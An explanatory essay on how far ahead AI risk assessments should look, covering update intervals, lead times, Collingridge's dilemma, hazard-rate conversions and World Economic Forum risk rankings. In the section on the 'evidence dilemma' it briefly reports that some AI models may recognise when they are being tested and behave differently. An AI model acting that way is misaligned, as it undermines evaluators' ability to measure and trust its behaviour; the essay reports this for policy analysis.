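# Choosing the time horizon for AI risk assessments: short-term pulse checks and longer exercises

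## What a time horizon is and how it differs from the frequency of an assessment

An AI risk assessment sets out which harms artificial intelligence may cause, how likely they are and how bad they would be. Governments, international bodies and academic groups all make them, and the period they cover varies, as two British publications show. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, covers about two years. It consists of short judgements, most with a graded likelihood, on matters such as how attackers will exploit known software flaws. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in 2026 by the Government Office for Science, describes five ways the world might look in 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives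 no likelihoods for these scenarios, and officials are meant to test their policies against each one. Someone deciding which systems to patch this year needs the NCSC's document and has little use for the scenarios, while the reverse is probably true for a department planning how to retrain workers.

### Four lengths of time

The time horizon of an assessment is how far ahead it looks, counted from the date of its judgements. The assessment the NCSC published on 7 May 2025 covers the period "between now and 2027", which means about 20 months if the period stops when 2027 begins and nearly 32 if it runs to the end of that year. Some of its judgements look well beyond 2027. For example, the NCSC expects that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will be critical to cyber resilience "for the decade to come". Strictly, each judgement has its own horizon, and the one in the title applies to most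 of them.

A time horizon also shrinks when an assessment is repeated with the same end date. GO-Science made its first set of 2030 scenarios in 2023, about seven years ahead. The 2026 set also ends in 2030, so it covers about four years.

The update interval is the time between one edition of an assessment and the next, and it can be short even when the horizon is very long. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a clear example. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The eighth wave of questions opened on 20 April 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), the ninth on 19 May (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026) and the tenth on 16 June (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), so they were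 about four weeks apart. The ninth wave included questions about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, while the eighth included a question about the end of 2026, some eight months away.

A monthly survey does not ask every question every month. LEAP changes its subject from wave to wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute waited nine months to repeat an early question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Anyone following a particular risk needs to know how often the survey repeats its questions about that risk.

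Some forecasts are now updated faster than any human panel could manage. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the institute's dashboard, on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic events, with updates in close to real time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI with transformative capabilities emerges in the late 2020s. Their argument supports updating assessments more often, but it does not by itself justify a shorter horizon. They also value forecasting because it can clarify the options for longer-term preparation.

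Production time is the time between collecting the evidence or judgements and publishing the result, and it uses up part of the horizon. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reported a poll about the next 18 months. The poll closed on 25 May 2024 and the report came out in September, so about a fifth of the period had passed before readers saw the answers. GO-Science made its first scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, by which time they had lost at least as large a share of their horizon. The delay also distorts the apparent interval between updates. GO-Science published the second set 14 months after the first, but the thinking in the two sets is about three years apart.

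Lead time is the time between the decision to act and the response taking effect. Unlike the other three, it is a property of the response, and the people who make an assessment may not know it. A security patch may take days and a new law may take years, even if both address the same threat.

It is easy to commission an assessment and specify only its time horizon or only its frequency. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended an international scientific panel that would issue an annual report, quarterly digests on particular themes and ad hoc reports on emerging issues. The recommendation specified how often the panel would issue its regular reports, but not how far ahead any of the reports should look. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025.

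AI researchers also use "time horizon" to mean something else, which can cause confusion. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. GO-Science reports that this time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, at a success rate of around 50 per cent. Here the term refers to what models can do, not how far ahead anyone is looking. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the phrase in both senses in reports on the same survey.

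### Pulse checks and longer exercises

"Pulse check" is an informal term with no official definition. People generally use it to mean a short, repeatable assessment of the present and the near future, up to about two years ahead. The NCSC's assessment fits that description, although the agency does not use the term. The UN poll was called "AI Risk Global Pulse Check", and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described it both as a snapshot of expert perceptions and as part of a horizon-scanning exercise, a term that many readers would associate with a much longer view. A longer exercise looks about five years or more ahead and usually takes months to produce.

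An assessment may fit neither group. The 2026 GO-Science scenarios have a horizon between the two, even though the office made them by the same method as the 2023 set. An institution can also use different horizons for different assessments. The UN office that ran the poll on risks polled experts on AI's benefits three months later and asked about the next three years.

### The basic instruments

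A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Most of the difficulty is in defining the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecast can also be conditional. In the same survey wave, the institute asked about catastrophe first in a world of slow AI progress and then in one of rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues would like more conditional forecasts, because a decision-maker can learn little from "20 per cent" alone about whether a given course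 of action would change the figure.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. It usually has no probability attached. GO-Science combined six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, in different ways to produce five scenarios. It left likelihoods out of scope, and they would have been hard to assign. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five or pass from one into another, so 100 per cent can't be divided cleanly among them. The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the British government, because officials are supposed to use them to test possible interventions.

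In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, asking about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues or to the majority. Repeating the survey helps clear up disagreements that arose only because people read a definition differently, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to be real. The results are still opinions, and Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Delphi is a method for collecting answers, which can be forecasts, as many were in this study.

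The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It states its judgements using the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a fixed scale on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. For example, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent, which is well above what many readers would guess. The agency publishes a single judgement, so readers cannot see how far its analysts disagreed, as they can with a survey. Because some of the evidence is secret, outsiders can check the judgements against later events but cannot fully retrace how the agency reached them.

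### Eight assessments side by side

The table lists these assessments and one more survey, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), who asked thousands of AI researchers about the future of their field. The rows are ordered roughly from the nearest horizon to the farthest, and the UN panel, which has no stated horizon, comes last.

| Assessment | Time horizon | Update interval | Method | Intended user |
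|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, pulse check (May 2024) | 18 months | Single poll | Poll of 348 experts in 68 countries | The Advisory Body, for its advice to the Secretary-General and member states |
| NCSC (May 2025) | About two years, to 2027 | About 16 months after the previous edition | Intelligence judgements on a probability scale | Organisations of all sizes, the public sector, cyber security professionals |
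| GO-Science, second set (June 2026) | About four years, to 2030 | About three years after the making of the first set | Five scenarios | Policymakers across British government |
| Saeri and colleagues (late 2025) | Five years, to late 2030 | Single study | Delphi study in three rounds | Decision-makers dividing limited resources among risks |
| GO-Science, first set (made in 2023) | About seven years, to 2030 | First edition | Five scenarios | Policymakers across British government |
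| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Months to 2100, depending on the question | About four weeks between waves; longer for a repeated question | Survey of experts, superforecasters and the public | Decision-makers planning for likely futures |
| Grace and colleagues (survey of 2023) | Decades, depending on the question | One year after the previous survey | Survey of AI researchers | Readers of a research journal |
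| UN scientific panel, as the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed it | None named | Annual, with quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | Review of research by appointed experts | Scientists, policymakers, member states |

The poll with the shortest horizon ran only once, while the survey whose questions extend to 2100 is repeated every four weeks. Assessments also differ in purpose. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), LEAP is meant to help decision-makers plan for likely futures. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that the original GO-Science scenarios were meant to make policies resilient across different futures, including unlikely ones.

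### Near and distant, mild and severe

An assessment with an 18-month horizon differs from an assessment of "short-term risks", a phrase tied to a dispute over which AI risks deserve attention. Sætra and Danaher (2023) describe the dispute in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that such warnings were speculative and drew attention away from existing harms. Ryan Calo pointed to privacy, bias and environmental damage. Joanna Bryson called existential risk a fantasy and saw the statement as an attempt to interfere with regulation. The dispute was partly about resources, since money and attention spent on one set of risks may not be available for the other.

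In that argument, "long-term" came to stand for extinction and loss of control, and "short-term" for harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The labels therefore also marked differences in severity and certainty, and to a fair extent in politics. Sætra and Danaher instead propose a risk matrix, a common tool in corporate risk management, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Neither axis is time, so one could fill in one matrix for the next 18 months and another for the next 20 years, and the same risk might land in a different place in each.

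Existing assessments already mix near-term and long-term concerns that are often treated as separate. Saeri and colleagues asked about catastrophic outcomes, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much milder outcome over a longer period: whether AI will make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The UN poll used the same 18-month horizon for discrimination, a common near-term concern, and unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a common long-term one.

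Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics see the choice of which risks to rate as political, and are unlikely to fill in the matrix with people whose motives they distrust. The objection has some force for horizons too, because a ministry that commissions only 18-month assessments will seldom hear about harms that take ten years to build up, whatever its intentions. The horizon matters even for a single, well-defined catastrophe, since a rare event is more likely to happen within 30 years than within 18 months. One assessment can therefore rate a danger as negligible and another rate it as grave, even though their experts agree about it completely.

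## Working back from the decision the assessment must support

An end date such as 2030 or a round number such as 18 months is easy to write into a commission, but it may have no connection with what the reader has to decide. It is safer to start from the decision. The person commissioning the assessment names the decision and whoever will take it, lists the possible responses (including doing nothing) and estimates the lead time of each one. The assessment then has to look at least this far ahead:

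minimum time horizon = production time + lead time + period the response should cover

The sum includes production time because it uses up part of the horizon. It includes the last term because a response that took effect on the final day of the horizon would appear to have a cost and no benefit. If the responses have different lead times, the slowest one still under serious consideration sets the horizon. Otherwise the quick responses will look better merely because their benefits arrive within the horizon.

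Planners in other fields reason similarly. *Rethinking adaptation for a +4°C world* (Stafford Smith and colleagues, 2011) defines the "decision lifetime" of a climate measure as its lead time plus the time over which its consequences play out. The lead time starts when someone first considers the measure, before the decision itself. Counting from that earlier point is useful because a ministry may receive an assessment in spring and settle nothing until winter, and those months are part of the horizon too. Manning's *How long should the forecasting horizon be?* advises demand planners in supply chains to concentrate on the horizon that fits the lead times of their decisions, since they have no time to review three-year forecasts for every product. A team assessing AI risks has the same reason not to look 20 years ahead at everything.

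Lead times are hard to estimate. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots, proposes measuring three delays separately: how long a change takes to show up in reports, how long institutions take to respond, and how long the distribution of gains and losses takes to adjust. The empirical work has not been done yet, so for now the best guide is probably how long similar responses took in the past, and official timetables are a poor substitute.

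### Four decisions and their horizons

The table applies the rule to four decisions. The lead time for the law comes from the history of the EU AI Act. All other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Decision | Production time | Lead time | Period to cover | Minimum horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent software fix | 2 days | 1 week | 6 months | Just over 6 months |
| Three-year budget | 6 months | 9 months | 3 years | 4 years 3 months |
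| Law like the EU AI Act | 1 year | About 6 years 6 months | 5 years | About 12 years 6 months |
| Training of doctoral specialists | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years | 12 years |

For an urgent software fix, almost any horizon is long enough, but the time it takes to produce the assessment is an obstacle. The UN's 2024 poll took about four months to reach its readers, and attackers could exploit an open flaw for all of that time. An assessment that looks two years ahead, such as the NCSC's, is more useful for the slower decision of how many people to employ to find and close such flaws.

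A budget round has a fixed timetable, so an assessment published a month after the ministry settles its spending may have to wait three years for the next round. When an assessment is meant to inform a budget round, it can be worth giving up some detail to finish on time.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are. It took over three years to pass, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, as the law firm Cooley records in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems,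 such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was to give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish the technical standards that companies need to work out how to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Enforcement depends on national market surveillance authorities, which received their powers on 2 August 2026, but a country can use those powers only if it has set up such an authority.

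In August 2024, an assessment meant to cover the first two years of the stand-alone rules in operation would have needed a four-year horizon on the official timetable, ignoring the time needed to produce it. After the delay, those four years include only eight months of the rules in operation and end just as the product rules begin. The wait for the stand-alone rules grew from 24 months to 40, so it is sensible to allow a large margin for delay when a horizon depends on a law's timetable.

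Legislators can also move quickly. The same amendment prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council of the EU, puts the start of the ban in December 2026, about five months after the Council's final vote. The amendment also cut the grace period for companies to make AI-generated content identifiable from six months to three. National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in regulation. It is therefore better to estimate a lead time for each important provision than a single one for the whole law.

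Training a workforce raises a different difficulty, because it is hard to know what to train people for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN set up in 2025, reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. Its suggested remedies range from secondments to regulators, which could begin within months, to AI literacy in schools, which may take more than a decade to reach the workforce, with reskilling of public servants and joint doctoral programmes in between. But the panel's evidence on jobs is mixed, with a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Danish data. A forecast of the skills a ministry will need in 12 years would therefore be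 partly guesswork. Short courses that the ministry can change each year don't need such a forecast, and shortening the lead time in this way is often a good alternative to looking further ahead.

### An invented example: the three-year safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million, takes three years to build and, once finished, averts a loss of £200 million if the harm occurs. The chance of the harm is 1 per cent over years 1 and 2 combined, and 12 per cent over years 4 and 5 combined. The risk in year 3 does not affect the choice, because the safeguard would not be finished in time to prevent harm that year.

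In a two-year assessment, the expected loss is 2, which is 1 per cent of 200. The safeguard costs 10, so the decision-maker rejects it. It would still be under construction during those two years, so it could not avert any of that loss. With a five-year assessment, the decision-maker can count the loss that the safeguard would avert in years 4 and 5. That loss is 24, which is 12 per cent of 200, so the safeguard is worth building, with a net gain of 14.

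More frequent updates can't make up for a horizon that is shorter than the lead time. If the two-year assessment were repeated every year, the edition made at the end of year 1 would cover years 2 and 3 and give no warning. The next edition, made at the end of year 2, would cover years 3 and 4 and include the danger, but a safeguard begun then would not be ready until the end of year 5.

The 12 per cent is the number most open to doubt. The safeguard breaks even at 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 200 is 10. A decision-maker who goes by expected values can therefore tolerate much disagreement among experts. If their estimates range from 2 to 22 per cent and average 12, the expected loss averted is still 24.

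The answer can change if it is uncertain whether the danger will grow at all. Suppose the true chance for years 4 and 5 is either 12 per cent or only 1 per cent. A decision-maker who thinks both equally likely should still build, because the average chance is 6.5 per cent and the averted loss is 13. One who puts only 30 per cent on the higher figure should not, because the average falls to 4.3 per cent and the averted loss to 8.6. Building becomes the better choice at about 36 per cent confidence in the higher figure.

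One option is to wait for better evidence. Suppose a year of free research would settle which figure is right, and the 12 per cent divides equally between years 4 and 5. A safeguard begun a year late would miss year 4, so it would avert 12 instead of 24, and the net gain would fall from 14 to 2. A middle option is to pay 2 for the first year's work now and the other 8 only if the research confirms the danger. The table gives the expected net gain from each option.

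| Confidence in the 12 per cent figure | Build now | Wait a year, then decide | Start now, review after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | −3.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 per cent | −1.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 50 per cent | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 80 per cent | 9.6 | 1.6 | 10.8 |

Starting now with a review is the best option in every row because it saves the year that waiting would lose and limits the cost of a false alarm. Waiting would be better if confidence were below about 14 per cent. The advantage also depends on when the payments are made, because the review would save very little if nearly all the cost fell in the first year.

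Doubt about the lead time can matter as much as doubt about the harm. If construction overran by 16 months, the same length as the delay to the EU's stand-alone rules, the safeguard would be ready for only the last eight months of year 5. It would then avert an expected loss of 8 within the five years, which is less than its cost, even if everyone were sure of the 12 per cent. It might still be worth building if it lasted ten years, but a five-year assessment leaves out the benefits after year 5.

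### Collingridge's dilemma and late evidence

David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma or the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the early stages of a technology, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

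Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time these were obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises that change also meets political resistance, because a successful technology attracts people with an interest in keeping it.

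The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" of the same kind. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Rapid AI progress makes the problem worse. According to the panel, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel also gives reasons why waiting may not bring clear evidence. Developers control much of the safety data that governments receive, a model may have memorised the answers to a published test, and some models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommends harder tests, research into how models work internally, and monitoring after release.

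Collingridge thought that decision-makers should give up on predicting the effects of a new technology and choose options that they can easily correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover and undo. Genus and Stirling list Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology, including a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. In the invented example, starting now with a review after a year is the easily corrected option.

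Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. The objection seems right, since the choice in the example between waiting and starting now depends on one's confidence in the danger. But the estimate can be rough. The decision-maker only has to know whether that confidence is above or below 14 per cent, so the difference between 50 and 60 per cent wouldn't change the choice. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since people could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908.

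There is still a case for acting early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last, and that early design choices will shape later problems. It adds that inaction would be extremely harmful if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, which it treats as uncertain. But acting early can also produce bad rules. The Centre for Future Generations thinks the EU AI Act may have been premature and could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. An expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on European AI policy, said that the act took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. Most participants in the study nevertheless expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up.

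*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. They neither wait for definitive proof nor impose broad restrictions based on speculation. The weakness of this approach is that revising controls also takes time. The EU's amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators gave the high-risk deadlines the utmost priority. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* suggests shortening such delays by agreeing in advance on triggers for adjusting the rules. Legislators could then debate the changes before the evidence arrives, provided they can agree on what to measure.

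### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

The lead-time rule requires some assessments to look many years ahead, which invites the complaint that distant risks take money and attention away from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it could not rule out catastrophe.

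Sætra and Danaher reply that organisations routinely manage near and distant risks together. They imagine a chemical company that faces toxic spills now and, in the longer run, the end of its carbon-intensive business. Competent executives would prepare for both. Two principles of risk management are that the effort spent on a risk should be proportionate to it and that responses to different risks should fit together. Taking a risk seriously doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (such as an insurer) or stop the activity that causes it. So a government could assess the risk of human extinction from AI and decide to tolerate it for now.

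Sætra and Danaher also accept that the critics have a point if attention is scarce. They think the two sides could then argue about how scarce it is and whether there are enough resources for both kinds of risk. Whether concern about one kind crowds out the other is therefore partly a factual question.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) goes further in defence of looking at distant dangers, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Likewise, spending 10 on the safeguard breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of harm if the loss would be 200, but at a 0.05 per cent chance if the loss would be 20,000. An obvious objection is that one could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from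 tiny. Those estimates are disputed, however, and his answer supports studying a risk, which is fairly cheap, more strongly than it supports an expensive safeguard.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on attention. It reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All then rated various outcomes of AI.

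The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which every group considered more likely than existential harms. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect.

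This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed stock of worry about AI. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post on the findings, treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Reading five headlines influences people much less than years of news coverage does. The experiments also measured public opinion, while the critics' complaint is about money as well as attention. Even if people can worry more about every risk at once, money a ministry spends on one risk is no longer available for the others.

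In that situation, one response displaces another. If the ministry could use the 10 to prevent present harms worth 30, it would gain 20, compared with 14 from the invented safeguard, so it should deal with the present harms first. With a budget of 20, it should do both. It can make either comparison only if its assessments cover both periods.

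## Comparing risks stated over different periods

Suppose a ministry has two assessments of the risk of a serious AI incident. One group of experts puts the chance at 5 per cent over the next two years, and a different group puts the chance of the same incident at 10 per cent over the next five. The second group is slightly less worried, even though its figure is twice as high, because 5 per cent over two years amounts to about 12 per cent over five if the danger stays the same from year to year.

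A risk percentage means very little without a time period. If the risk is constant, 5 per cent a month amounts to 46 per cent over a year, whereas 5 per cent over 30 years is less than 0.2 per cent a year. Periods can differ even within one document. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, assesses some risks over two years and others over five.

### Converting at a constant hazard rate

The usual conversion between periods assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. If it is constant, a year without the event does not change the risk for the next year.

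It is easier to start with the chance that nothing happens. To reach the end of year 5 without an incident, the world must get through year 1, then year 2 and so on, so the chances of getting through each year multiply. Let p be the known probability over t years, and s the chance of getting through one year. Then:

s^t = 1 − p

s = (1 − p)^(1/t)

The chance of getting through T years is s^T, which equals (1 − p)^(T/t). The probability of an incident within T years is the remainder:

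P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

For converting a two-year risk to a five-year risk, T/t is 5/2, or 2.5. If the two-year risk is 5 per cent, the chance of getting through five years without the event is 0.95^2.5, or 0.880, so the five-year risk is 12.0 per cent. If the two-year risk is 25 per cent, the chance is 0.75^2.5, or 0.487, and the five-year risk is 51.3 per cent.

Multiplying by 2.5 works well for small risks but overstates large ones, because it adds the full risk of year 4 even in futures where the incident already happened in year 1.

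| Risk over two years | Five-year risk, multiplying by 2.5 | Five-year risk, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 23.2 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 51.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 125 per cent | 82.3 per cent |

For survey results, it is better to convert each expert's answer and then take the average than to convert the average itself. Suppose half of a panel says 50 per cent over two years and the other half says zero. The average is 25 per cent, which the formula converts to 51 per cent over five years. Converting the answers first gives 82 per cent for one half and zero for the other, an average of 41 per cent. This is possible only if the organisers publish individual answers.

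The formula also applies only to events that either happen within the period or don't. It isn't useful for discrimination by hiring software, which already happens and so has a probability close to 100 per cent over any period. The useful measure of such a harm is the number of people it affects each year.

### When the hazard rate changes

If the risk over five years is 10 per cent, the risk over the first two years could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. If the hazard is constant, the two-year risk is 1 − 0.9^(2/5), or 4.1 per cent.

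If the hazard instead doubles each year, starting at h, the five years contribute h, 2h, 4h, 8h and 16h, which add up to 31h. The first two years contribute 3h, or 3/31 of the total. The exponent in the formula is the share of the total hazard that falls in the chosen years, which is 2/5 when every year contributes equally and 3/31 here. The two-year risk is therefore 1 − 0.9^(3/31), or about 1.0 per cent. The answer is the same whether the hazard jumps at the start of each year or grows smoothly through the year.

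A hazard can also fall, as it does when more companies fix a software flaw that attackers exploit. The table shows the risk accumulated by the end of each year in three cases with the same five-year total.

| By the end of | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles each year | Hazard halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Year 2 | 4.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
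| Year 3 | 6.1 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| Year 4 | 8.1 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| Year 5 | 10.0 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 10.0 per cent |

A two-year assessment can look reassuring while the risk is growing fast. In the doubling case, it would correctly report a risk of 1.0 per cent. Extending that figure with the constant-hazard formula would give 2.5 per cent over five years, a quarter of the true risk. Over ten years the formula would give 5 per cent, while a hazard that kept doubling would give 97 per cent. Few hazards are likely to double every year for a decade, but the gap shows that a long extrapolation depends much more on the assumption about the hazard than on the two-year figure.

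Repeating the short assessment would reveal the growth. If no incident happened in the meantime, four yearly assessments would report 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 7.8 per cent. But the third figure, produced at the end of year 2, would still be slightly below the 4.1 per cent that a constant hazard would have produced at the start. By then it would be too late to start the three-year safeguard from the earlier example.

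For many kinds of AI misuse, it is hard to defend the assumption of a constant hazard, because the systems keep getting more capable and more people use them. Defences improve too, so rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself show that the hazard doubles every year, or even rises. Some risks also depend on particular dates. If the concern is a faked video disrupting a national election, and the next election is 30 months away, nearly all of the five-year risk may fall after the period covered by a two-year assessment.

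The best remedy is to ask the same people about both periods. If they say 1 per cent over two years and 10 per cent over five, the chance of an incident in years 3 to 5, given none in the first two, is (10 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 9.1 per cent. That is roughly 3 per cent a year, compared with 0.5 per cent a year in the first two years. This calculation requires no assumption about how the hazard changes over time. It also works for longer periods, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

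### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks one group of people about risks over several periods, but it does not ask for probabilities. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. AI ranked 31st and 6th in the *Global Risks Report 2025*, and 29th and 6th in *Global Risks 2034*, from the edition before that.

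The rankings come from a survey of experts and leaders in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. For the 2026 edition, 1,105 respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of risks on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a two-year period and once for a ten-year period. According to the World Economic Forum's methodology, each risk's score is the simple average of these ratings. AI scored 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten.

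For the year ahead, the survey instead asked people to pick the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, with 4 per cent of the 1,302 votes. The same survey ranked AI 30th for two years and 5th for ten. AI could rank higher for one year than for two, even though the longer period includes the shorter one, because a vote records only each person's top choice, and about 50 people were enough to put AI in the top ten. An average severity score also counts everyone else's opinion of AI.

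### Why AI ranks higher at ten years

AI's average score was 1.78 points higher over ten years than over two, on a scale with only six points between top and bottom. This partly supports the simplest explanation, that the respondents expect AI to become more dangerous. But nearly every risk scored higher over the longer period, and in the 2025 edition all 33 did, so part of AI's rise may be a general effect of looking further ahead.

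That effect could come from the question itself. If respondents rate the worst harm they expect at any time during the period, a ten-year score should be at least as high as a two-year score, even for a danger that never changes. Yet the average for geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) was lower over ten years. Some respondents were presumably thinking of conditions around 2036, or of a typical year. Others may have added up the harm over the whole decade. The published averages mix these interpretations.

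Vagueness about distant events could also raise the scores. The Forum defines the AI risk as intended or unintended negative consequences for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Over ten years, that can mean almost anything, and it is easy to give something so broad a high rating. The 2025 edition notes that views of long-term technological risks have been among the most volatile in the report's 20-year history, partly because the list of risks kept changing. In 2006 it included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields.

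Vagueness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. If it were, "frontier technologies", which includes quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering, would probably have climbed at least as far as AI. It rose only from 33rd to 25th, although its severity score had the fourth-largest increase. AI's ten-year rank has also been steady across three editions, at 6th, 6th and 5th.

The two-year rank is harder to explain. If respondents in the 2024 edition had correctly foreseen a steady rise in danger, AI should have started to climb the two-year list by 2026, because two of the eight years between the two horizons had passed. It stayed at about 30th, which fits the idea that people keep placing the danger far in the future. This evidence is weak, because a hazard that doubles each year grows most in the later years, and because AI's two-year score could have risen without changing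 its rank if other scores rose too.

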